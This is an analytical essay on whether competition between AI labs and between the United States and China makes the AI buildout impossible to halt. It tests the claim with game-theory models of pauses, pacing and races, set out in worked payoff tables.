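# Whether competition makes the AI buildout impossible to halt

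## The claim and the basic games behind it

The AI buildout is the construction of data centres, chips and power supply for artificial intelligence, and the training of ever stronger models on them. The United States and China are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into it. Some of the people leading the work, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement in 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many builders and officials say they cannot stop, because a company or country that did would fall behind while a rival developed the technology anyway.

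The competitors want different things. Frontier labs train models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot follow some months behind. Cloud companies, including Microsoft and Google, own the data centres. Nvidia designs the leading chips and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces them; a chipmaker can profit from a race whoever is ahead. Lenders and private investors supply money. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke in November 2025 of bringing banks and private equity together to do so, according to Newsio's *Trump AI czar Sacks says ‘no federal bailout for AI’* (2025). The American and Chinese governments also compete, though their own companies do not always support their aims. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America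 Lose The Race With China*, from the same month, put the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold, worth one to two years, and described how Nvidia was lobbying to sell advanced chips to China.

### The claim in four steps

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stark version of the claim in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than the smartest people, to give its first owner complete military dominance, so a country a few months behind might stay behind for good. Two governments that believed this would both want to race. Any arms control between them would be "extremely unstable", because either could start a secret crash programme. Mint's *America versus China* quotes Donald Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites the venture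 capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. Companies reason similarly about one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe a firm that expects a rival to press ahead if the firm itself slows down. They name Andreessen, Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen as people who have made versions of the argument.

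Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down but rejects a stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first reason concerns rivals, and the other two would still apply if Anthropic had no competitors.

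Taken apart, the claim has four steps:

1. Each competitor fears that a rival will overtake it.
2. None will therefore stop alone.
3. No agreement to stop together would hold.
4. If one company fails, its capacity only passes to another.

The buildout is impossible to halt only if all four are true, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. For example, the fear of being overtaken could be sincere but exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not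 eliminate it, so the United States might not need China to sign an agreement before regulating.

Whether anyone would stop alone depends partly on the company. Amodei writes that "we would stop" if the belief that AI can be safe ever changed. In June 2026 Anthropic said, in a passage Dawn quotes, that one lab could pause immediately but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause, since it would mainly change who is in front. Fortune (2026) reported that the company favoured a pause if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped on the same terms. Anthropic could therefore stop alone, but it is deterred by how little that would achieve.

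The history of nuclear nonproliferation is used to support opposite views of whether agreements work. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that there were five recognised nuclear powers when the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty began and that four more countries have since acquired the bomb. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, counts nonproliferation among the world's more impressive feats of coordination. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, also lists restraint that needed no treaty between countries, such as human cloning, which hardly anyone pursues. Whether an agreement holds depends largely on what a country could gain by cheating. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point in a footnote, arguing that the arms cuts of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a crash programme could not have overturned the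 balance, while a world with no warheads would tempt everybody to build them. Four more nuclear states in half a century is tolerable if latecomers only reach parity, but even one violation is too many if a lead of a few months means dominance.

Some critics of a pause never address this step. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a debate in which one side keeps proposing that America and China pause together, with monitoring, and the other keeps replying that China would race ahead if America paused alone. That reply supports the second step, which the first side had conceded at the start.

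The fourth step has the least to do with game theory. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025 because, he said, America had at least five major frontier companies: "If one fails, others will take its place." Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, wrote in *A tale of two AI capitalisms* that Google could readily step in if OpenAI failed. Both were thinking of a single company failing. If lenders lost confidence in the whole sector, the companies that should take over might be short of money at the same time.

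### Four things that stopping can mean

People who argue about stopping AI often mean different things by it. Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, in Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2023 debate in which the participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what they meant by a pause.

A halt could mean stopping construction. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a bill that would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States. A halt could also mean stopping the training of stronger models. The pause supporter in Alexander's dialogue wants something close to this, and would let both countries keep running the systems people already use. Slowing down is different from either kind of halt. When it means holding back the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, its advocates call it pacing. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must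 Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Switching off existing systems would go well beyond any of these proposals.

If construction were banned, companies could still train stronger models on the chips they already had. If training were banned, data centres would still serve paying customers, which would give companies a reason to build more. Neither ban would address the danger from models already running. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk continues during a pause for as long as capability exceeds safety. An argument that nobody will ever switch off ChatGPT may well be right, but it does not support the view that nobody could forgo the next, larger training run.

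### Payoffs, dominant choices and Nash equilibrium

The second and third steps are claims about incentives, and small games are a good way to check them. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. A choice is dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than the alternative, whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explain Nash equilibrium with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, so a game can have more than one stable outcome, and nothing guarantees that the players reach the better one.

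Grace's model of an arms race has two rules. Building weapons costs one unit, and a side that ends up with more weapons takes everything the other side owns, which is worth ten. A side that builds alone therefore gets 10 − 1 = 9, and the other side gets −10. If both build, each loses the one unit it spent. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
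|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back too and 9 by building. If B builds, A gets −10 by holding back and −1 by building. Building is therefore the dominant strategy for A and, by symmetry, for B. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which both build and get −1 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built.

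Trust doesn't help, because A would gain nine units by building even if it were certain that B would hold back. The payoffs have to change. An inspector who could fine every builder more than nine units would make holding back the dominant choice for both. So would a smaller prize. If the winner could take less than one unit from the loser, the weapons would cost more than they brought in.

Grace then adds the risk that the technology destroys everyone. If anybody builds, there is a 50% chance of ruin, in which both sides lose their ten units and builders also lose what they spent. Each side's payoff is then the average of the good and ruinous outcomes. For example, building alone earns half of 9 plus half of −11, which is −1.

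| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A no longer has a dominant choice. If B holds back, A does better to hold back (0 against −1), and if B builds, A does better to build (−6 against −10). Joint restraint and joint racing are both Nash equilibria, and restraint is better for both players. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt. Each side will hold back without the threat of a fine if it trusts the other enough to do the same. On these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks there is at least an 80% chance that B will. If the chance of ruin were 60%, a 50% chance of B holding back would be enough.

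Which game the players face depends on the chance of ruin, *p*. Building alone yields 9 − 20*p*, compared with 0 for joint restraint. Building when the rival also builds yields −1 − 10*p*, compared with −10 for standing aside. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 0.45 and a coordination game from there up to 0.9. Above 0.9, holding back is dominant, so a player should hold back even if the rival builds. Grace made these payoffs up, so the thresholds don't apply to the real world, but the order of the three regions is instructive. The outcome also depends on whether the players agree about the risk. If A believes it is 30% and B believes it is 60%, A will build regardless, and B, knowing this, will build too, even though B would prefer joint restraint.

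The right game may also depend on the decision being modeled. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for language models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint restraint to joint racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game that meets only the first condition within a single round. An unsafe developer earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. Unsafe development is therefore the dominant choice, but two unsafe players also earn more than two safe ones. This game is called Deadlock, and its players have nothing to negotiate about. The experiment becomes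 a prisoner's dilemma only over the whole race, once an unsafe player's accumulated risk of losing everything passes about 13%.

In Amodei's sentence, "infeasible" describes a dilemma, where everyone would welcome a joint stop but nobody can bring it about. "Undesirable" is closer to Deadlock, where the players would reject a joint stop even if someone offered it. Inspectors and treaties address the dilemma but not Deadlock.

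### Whether AI is a race at all

Both tables include a large prize for building alone, but companies' hurry does not prove that such a prize exists. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities racing their enemies to haul wooden horses through their own gates, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities haul in horses is poor evidence of what the horses contain.

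The economist Jason Furman doubts that the AI race has a finish line. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he expects America and China to keep learning from each other's discoveries. He compares frontier models to cars whose top speed rises from 300 to 500 miles an hour, which matters to few people besides racing drivers. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where second best may be useless. Winning might therefore be worth a lot to a defence ministry but little to the rest of the economy.

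Alexander argues from history in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity and got rich, but this did not shift the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford were early to the car, but Toyota came later and is just as important. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. AI would be different too if a system began improving itself so quickly that a six-month lead could become insurmountable overnight. Alexander, writing before GPT-5, was sceptical of that scenario. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its own successors. This is still far from an overnight leap, but it weakens the comparison with cars and electricity,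 and therefore the easiest reason for thinking that nobody needs to race.

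## Two countries deciding whether to accelerate

In Grace's tables, whichever side builds alone wins the prize. When two countries are both already working on AI, a cautious one might still come first, though with worse odds. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the American research organisation RAND, models that situation with the United States and China in mind. The prize in the model is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

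### The payoffs and the threshold

Without knowing the other's choice, each country decides whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff *A*. The other receives *B*, the value of adopting a technology that somebody else developed. The first-mover advantage is *A* − *B*.

Two countries that make the same choice each have a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability *x*, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both suffer harm *c* when AGI arrives, which covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers.

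The cautious option is not a halt, because both countries keep developing AGI whatever they choose. The model is about pacing.

Abraham and colleagues assign no numbers to their symbols. The last two columns below use *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3 as an illustration.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 | 60 |
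| Accelerate | Baseline | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 66 | 46 |
| Baseline | Accelerate | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 50 | 30 |

A country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival when the second row is larger than the first, which means (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*. In the example, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, and coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so the gain before subtracting the shared cost is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the shared cost is 10, accelerating against a cautious rival yields 66 instead of 60, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared cost is 30, accelerating yields only 46, so joint caution is a Nash equilibrium and the game is a coordination game.

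Two analysts who agree exactly on how dangerous AGI is could still disagree about which game the two countries are playing, because the threshold is sensitive to guesses that have little to do with catastrophe. If coming second were worth 60, because a latecomer could adopt the technology quickly, the threshold would fall to 8, and even a cost of 10 would be enough to produce a coordination game. If caution slowed a country so much that it had only a 10% chance of beating an accelerating rival, the threshold would be 32, and a cost of 30 would leave the countries in a prisoner's dilemma.

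### When the rival is already accelerating

If its rival accelerates, a country gets a payoff of 50 by accelerating and 34 by holding back when the cost *c* is 10. When *c* is 30, the payoffs are 30 and 14. The difference is 16 in both cases because one accelerating country is enough to trigger the whole cost. A country that holds back bears that cost too, and is less likely to come first. This is true however large *c* is.

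A country's own restraint therefore prevents the catastrophe only if the rival is restrained too. A country should hold back if *c*, multiplied by the probability that the rival holds back, is more than 16. That probability must be above about 53% if *c* is 30, and above 80% if *c* is 20. If *c* is 10, even certainty that the rival will hold back isn't enough. This is why Abraham and colleagues so strongly emphasize ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

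*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds the same cancellation in a continuous-time model and concludes that a larger potential catastrophe doesn't deter anyone once a race is under way. But Tan compares leading with following, so the result applies only when the rival will deploy AGI if you don't.

Abraham and colleagues list the assumption that one accelerator is enough to create the full danger among the limits of their model, and changing it can change the result. Suppose instead that each accelerating country adds its own danger, so that one accelerator lowers each country's payoff by 20 and two lower it by 40. Against a cautious rival, a country then gets 56 by accelerating and 60 by staying cautious. Against an accelerating rival, it gets 20 by accelerating and 24 by staying cautious. Caution is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither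 country needs to trust the other.

Suppose instead that the second country to accelerate does most of the damage, with total damage of 10 if one accelerates and 30 if both do. Each country then wants to do the opposite of its rival. It gets 66 instead of 60 by accelerating against a cautious rival, and 34 instead of 30 by holding back against an accelerating one. Game theorists call this chicken. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI because in their model it would require an odd assumption, such as that caution makes a country more likely to win. But no such assumption is needed if two accelerating countries are more dangerous than one.

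The expected harm, *c*, might also depend on who wins. In the RAND table, both countries lose *c* even if the cautious one comes first. If only an accelerated winner could cause the catastrophe, a lone accelerator would cause 70% of the expected harm. Accelerating would then be dominant for *c* up to about 23, the countries would face a coordination game between about 23 and 53, and caution would be dominant above about 53.

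Which version is right depends on the danger being considered. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to ruin everyone, a second reckless project adds little danger, but the risk of misuse plausibly grows with every country that cuts corners.

### Choosing again every round

Governments can revise their strategies, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round. With probability *p*, AGI does not arrive in that round, and the countries collect interim returns on the AI they have and play again. Otherwise, AGI arrives and the game ends with the payoffs in the table. The interim return is *C* for each country if both are cautious and *D* for each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets *F* and its cautious rival gets *E*.

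If each country has to stick to one strategy throughout, joint caution is stable when

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

Suppose the cost is 10 and there is a 90% chance each round that AGI does not arrive. The left side is then (0.1 / 0.9) × 6, or about 0.67, so caution would have to earn at least that much more per round than accelerating alone. That is unlikely, since faster progress usually brings a company more revenue. With a cost of 30, the left side is about −1.56, so joint caution could survive as long as accelerating alone earned no more than about 1.56 extra per round before AGI arrived. The profits from ordinary AI can therefore lead a country to accelerate even when the danger of AGI would otherwise have kept both countries cautious.

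Cooperation is easier if the countries can react to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider an agreement in which both stay cautious until one defects, and then both accelerate permanently. Suppose interim returns are the same whatever either country does, so they can be ignored. A defector gains 16 only if AGI arrives in the one round before its rival responds. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected gain is 1.6. But the defector bears the cost *c* no matter when AGI arrives. A cost of 10 is then enough to keep both countries cautious, although the same numbers produce a prisoner's dilemma in a single round.

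The threat of retaliation is still weaker than in a standard repeated game, where players who betray each other meet again and a patient player always has something to lose. AGI arrives only once, so a country that defects and wins in the same round never faces retaliation. This outcome is more likely the sooner AGI is expected. In the example, the threat no longer deters defection once the chance of AGI arriving in a round exceeds 62.5%.

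The length of a round also matters, because it represents the time a rival needs to notice a defection and respond. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each quarter. If the rival needs a year to notice, AGI has a 34% chance of arriving first, and the temptation to defect rises from 1.6 to 5.5.

Abraham and colleagues keep *p* constant, but it would presumably fall as AI approached AGI. If both countries could foresee a date after which they would accelerate anyway, the threat to accelerate after that date would deter neither of them. Cooperation could then break down in the round before that date, and in turn in each earlier round back to the present. Uncertainty about the date helps sustain cooperation, because neither country knows which round is the last in which a promise is worth keeping.

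Repetition can also make rivalry worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries sabotage each other. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the option of a preemptive strike each make that game more unstable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

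### A moratorium out of self-interest

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals. Roussel and colleagues make one the frontrunner and the other the laggard, and ask when a purely self-interested country would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. There are three possible outcomes for each player:

- **Safe win.** The country gets superintelligence first and keeps control of it. This is worth 1.
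- **Safe loss.** The rival gets there first and keeps control. This is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* runs from 0 (winning brings no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- **Catastrophe.** Nobody controls the superintelligence, and both players lose *C*, which can be greater than 1.

A country that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time if it raced and never if it paused. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave such catastrophes at least a 10% chance.

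Racing improves a country's odds of winning by an amount that depends on *σ*, the uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence. At *σ* = 0.1, one of the values Roussel and colleagues use, a country that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins 82% of the time instead of 50%.

If *P* is the frontrunner's chance of winning when both make the same choice, the laggard will join the frontrunner in a pause when

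*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *P* − 1.

The frontrunner will pause even if the laggard races when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

For a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with *σ* = 0.1, these work out to the following values of *C* in the four "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe.

| Frontrunner's chance *P* | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: only the frontrunner pauses | Safe Harmony: both pause |
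|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Losing without a catastrophe is worth zero here, so *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than total subordination to the rival, in units of the difference between winning and subordination. Between equals, a joint pause becomes stable once *C* reaches 1.6, and anyone who takes human extinction seriously would probably accept that a catastrophe is at least that much worse. But racing also remains stable until *C* reaches 8.9, so between 1.6 and 8.9 the countries still have to trust each other.

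The laggard is harder to persuade to be careful. A frontrunner with a large lead will probably win anyway, so it gives up little by being careful. The laggard's best hope is to cut corners while the frontrunner is careful. In this model, a long lead over China makes it easier for the US to be cautious, as American policymakers often assume, but it also means China would have to be more afraid before it joined in.

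A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes a moratorium easier. For two equal countries, cutting the prize *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for a stable joint pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty *σ* has nearly the same effect, because racing then improves a country's odds less.

The model assumes that if two countries pause, one of them still wins the race to superintelligence and neither faces any danger. This makes a moratorium look better than it should. If pausing left a 5% risk of catastrophe and racing kept the same advantage in speed, a joint pause between equal countries would need a *C* of 2.7 instead of 1.6 to be stable.

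Roussel and colleagues then argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic AI risks that November, and eleven countries and the European Union agreed in 2024 to set up a network of safety institutes. This is decent evidence that officials had begun to worry, but we can't infer much from it about whether they would forgo a chance of supremacy, since a government gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration. Roussel and colleagues themselves conclude that competition still dominates.

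### The argument that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong, has a model much like Grace's game with a risk of ruin. Its author calls ruin "doom". Restraint again means neither side builds superintelligence. The main difference is that one side still wins if both build it.

A country that builds alone is weighing the gain from winning against the risk of doom. It does better to hold back if the chance of doom is greater than

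gain from winning / (gain from winning + loss from doom).

The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt.

The essay responds to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so the loser never gets to retaliate. The essay answers that retaliation isn't needed if building AGI is already a bad bet. It adds that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. Anyone who agrees with them, and who thinks doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, should see the race as a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion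 and call the race a trust dilemma.

According to the essay, fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct because the threshold between the two games depends only on how building alone compares with nobody building, and a country cannot lose in either case. But fear of losing does raise the amount of trust a country needs in order to hold back. Suppose building carries a 20% chance of doom, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will. If losing is four times as bad, that chance must be at least 67%. So people who dread Chinese dominance can agree that the game is a stag hunt and still have good reason to race.

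The nine-to-one ratio also depends on who is choosing. One reader replied that a leader might expect superintelligence to let them live almost forever instead of dying of old age. For that leader, winning could be nearly as good as doom would be bad.

### What decides the verdict

Much of the disagreement comes from the models' different definitions of restraint. Suppose the RAND countries agreed to a permanent halt, which would give both nothing, and a country that broke it was certain to come first. With *A* = 100 and *B* = 20, breaking the halt alone would yield 100 − *c*, and a race would yield each country 60 − *c* on average. If the shared danger *c* were below 60, both countries would prefer a race to the halt, which makes the game Deadlock. From 60 to 100 it would be a prisoner's dilemma, and only above 100 a coordination game. For pacing, the coordination game started at 16. At a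 danger of 30, therefore, both countries have a reason to go slowly together but not to give up AGI. A temporary halt would fall in between, since the benefits would be delayed rather than lost.

The LessWrong essay avoids this problem by assuming that the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. On that assumption, AI brings no net benefit to the world, so stopping sacrifices nothing. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that if losing is less bad than winning is good, the game becomes Deadlock when the chance of doom is low enough. Someone like Amodei, who expects great benefits from AI, has no reason to accept that stopping sacrifices nothing.

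Contrary to the essay, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Its formula defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses by this measure. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so no amount of danger could make restraint worthwhile. The formula may well describe how some defence officials think, but it assumes most of the paper's conclusion.

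All of these tables also hold the rival's choice fixed while a country decides. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, objects that racing makes the other side more likely to race. Suppose that, in the RAND example with a cost of 10, China would match American restraint but might follow an American acceleration. Accelerating gives the United States 66 if China stays cautious and 50 if China follows. Its expected payoff exceeds the 60 from joint caution only if the chance that China follows is below 37.5%. The United States could therefore end up worse off by racing even where the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma.

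Unequal payoffs make restraint harder. Suppose one country gets only 20 from coming second, while the other gets 60 because it is good at adopting new technology. Their thresholds are then 16 and 8. If the shared cost is 10, the first country accelerates whatever the other does, and the second, which would have preferred joint caution, then accelerates too. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may be more focused on developing frontier models and China on spreading their use. If that is right, China could be the country more willing to hold back in this example, but its willingness alone would not stop either country from accelerating.

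Differing views of the danger work in much the same way, but they add a reason to race when each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Tan calculates this extra reason as the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by how much safer a country thinks its own AI would be. If the harm is 100, and a country believes its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%, the extra reason is worth 20. If the harm is 200, it is worth 40. So the more such a country fears catastrophe, the more it wants to build AGI first. Both countries can believe their own AGI would be safer, although at most one of them can be right.

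Finally, a country can be wrong about what its rival intends. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. China doesn't talk or act as if it were, at least in public, and neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They also point out that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China, which is odd behaviour for a government in a race. Public conduct can't rule out a secret programme. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that there is a race spreads. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 30, an American president who thought there was a 60% chance of Chinese restraint should hold back, and one who put it at 40% should accelerate.

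## How rivalry among companies sets the speed of research

In those games, two governments each pick one of two speeds. A company usually has several rivals, and it can move any fraction of its staff and chips from safety to capability. Much of the later work on such races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

### Teams that cut corners

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

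A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is zero, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is one.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the second team can overtake the leader only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than the gap in capability. It would then give up a safe win by the leader, worth (1 − *e*) times the leader's safety, where *e* is the enmity between teams, for a riskier win of its own, worth at most the leader's safety minus the gap. The two are equal when the leader's safety is the gap divided by *e*, so the leader can't be any safer than that without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 40%.

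Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
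| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A higher *µ* makes it safer, because a team then gains little from skimping on precautions compared with what it gains from skill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that an agreement to share the prize works like lower enmity.

Information about capabilities can raise or lower the risk. Two teams that discover they are nearly level will both cut corners, whereas teams that know nothing set their precautions for an average rival. But with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everything is public. Adding teams usually raises the risk but can lower it when capabilities are private, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. At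 an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model a race between two states in which luck plays a part, so the leader does not always win. They find that making each side's progress public is safer than keeping it private unless small leads decide the race, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. The case for secrecy therefore depends on how much a small lead is worth. The situation is most dangerous when a lab expects to win everything by arriving a week early.

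### What one more month is worth to a lab

In Armstrong's model, teams choose how careful to be, but the model doesn't include time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how long competing labs take to get from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls this the takeoff period. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety gets a fixed 5%, and the lab chooses a constant share for capability research.

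The hazard rate is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe here is mainly a loss of control over AI, which ruins every lab even if it happens at only one. The hazard rate is higher for more capable models and for faster jumps in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A delay therefore gives researchers more time to learn, but it also means living with dangerous models for longer.

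The cumulative hazard is the hazard added up over the whole period, and *V* is how much one more month of delay at every lab reduces it. *V* is roughly the percentage by which the extra month raises the chance of getting through safely. For example, if that chance is 25% and *V* is 8% a month, another month raises it to about 27%.

The model needs four more symbols:

- ***N*** is the number of labs, which is three in Gan's main scenario.
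- ***r*** is the monthly discount rate, or what a lab loses by getting its payoff a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
- ***k*** is the contest sensitivity, which measures how much the commercial prize depends on arriving early. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^*k*. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize instead of 33%.
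- ***s*** is the prize share, the part of the industry's final value that goes to whoever wins the contest. Gan sets it at one half. The labs keep the other half whoever wins.

Now suppose three labs are level and one considers taking an extra month. Its payoff would arrive a month later, which reduces its expected payoff by *r*, or 0.25%. It would also fall a month behind, so its chance of the prize would drop from 33.3% to about 31.7%. That reduces its expected payoff by *k*(*N* − 1)*s*/*N*, which is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 / 3, or 2.5%. The total loss is 2.75%.

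In return, the lab makes only its own models safer, and they account for a third of the industry's danger. The benefit is therefore *V*/*N*. The lab accepts the month if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*s*/*N*. Since a month is worth more the faster the labs are going, the race settles at the speed where the two sides are equal. Multiplying both by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*s* = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month.

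A common rule is a limit that binds every competitor at once. If all three labs wait together, nobody's odds of winning change, and the whole reduction in danger counts. The only cost is the discount rate, so the best common rule for the labs sets the speed where

*V* = *r* = 0.25% a month.

If a month of delay would raise the chance of a safe outcome from 25% to 26%, its *V* is about 4%. All three labs would vote for that delay, but none would delay alone.

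### The scenario and its assumptions

Gan turns these conditions into a scenario for three labs:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

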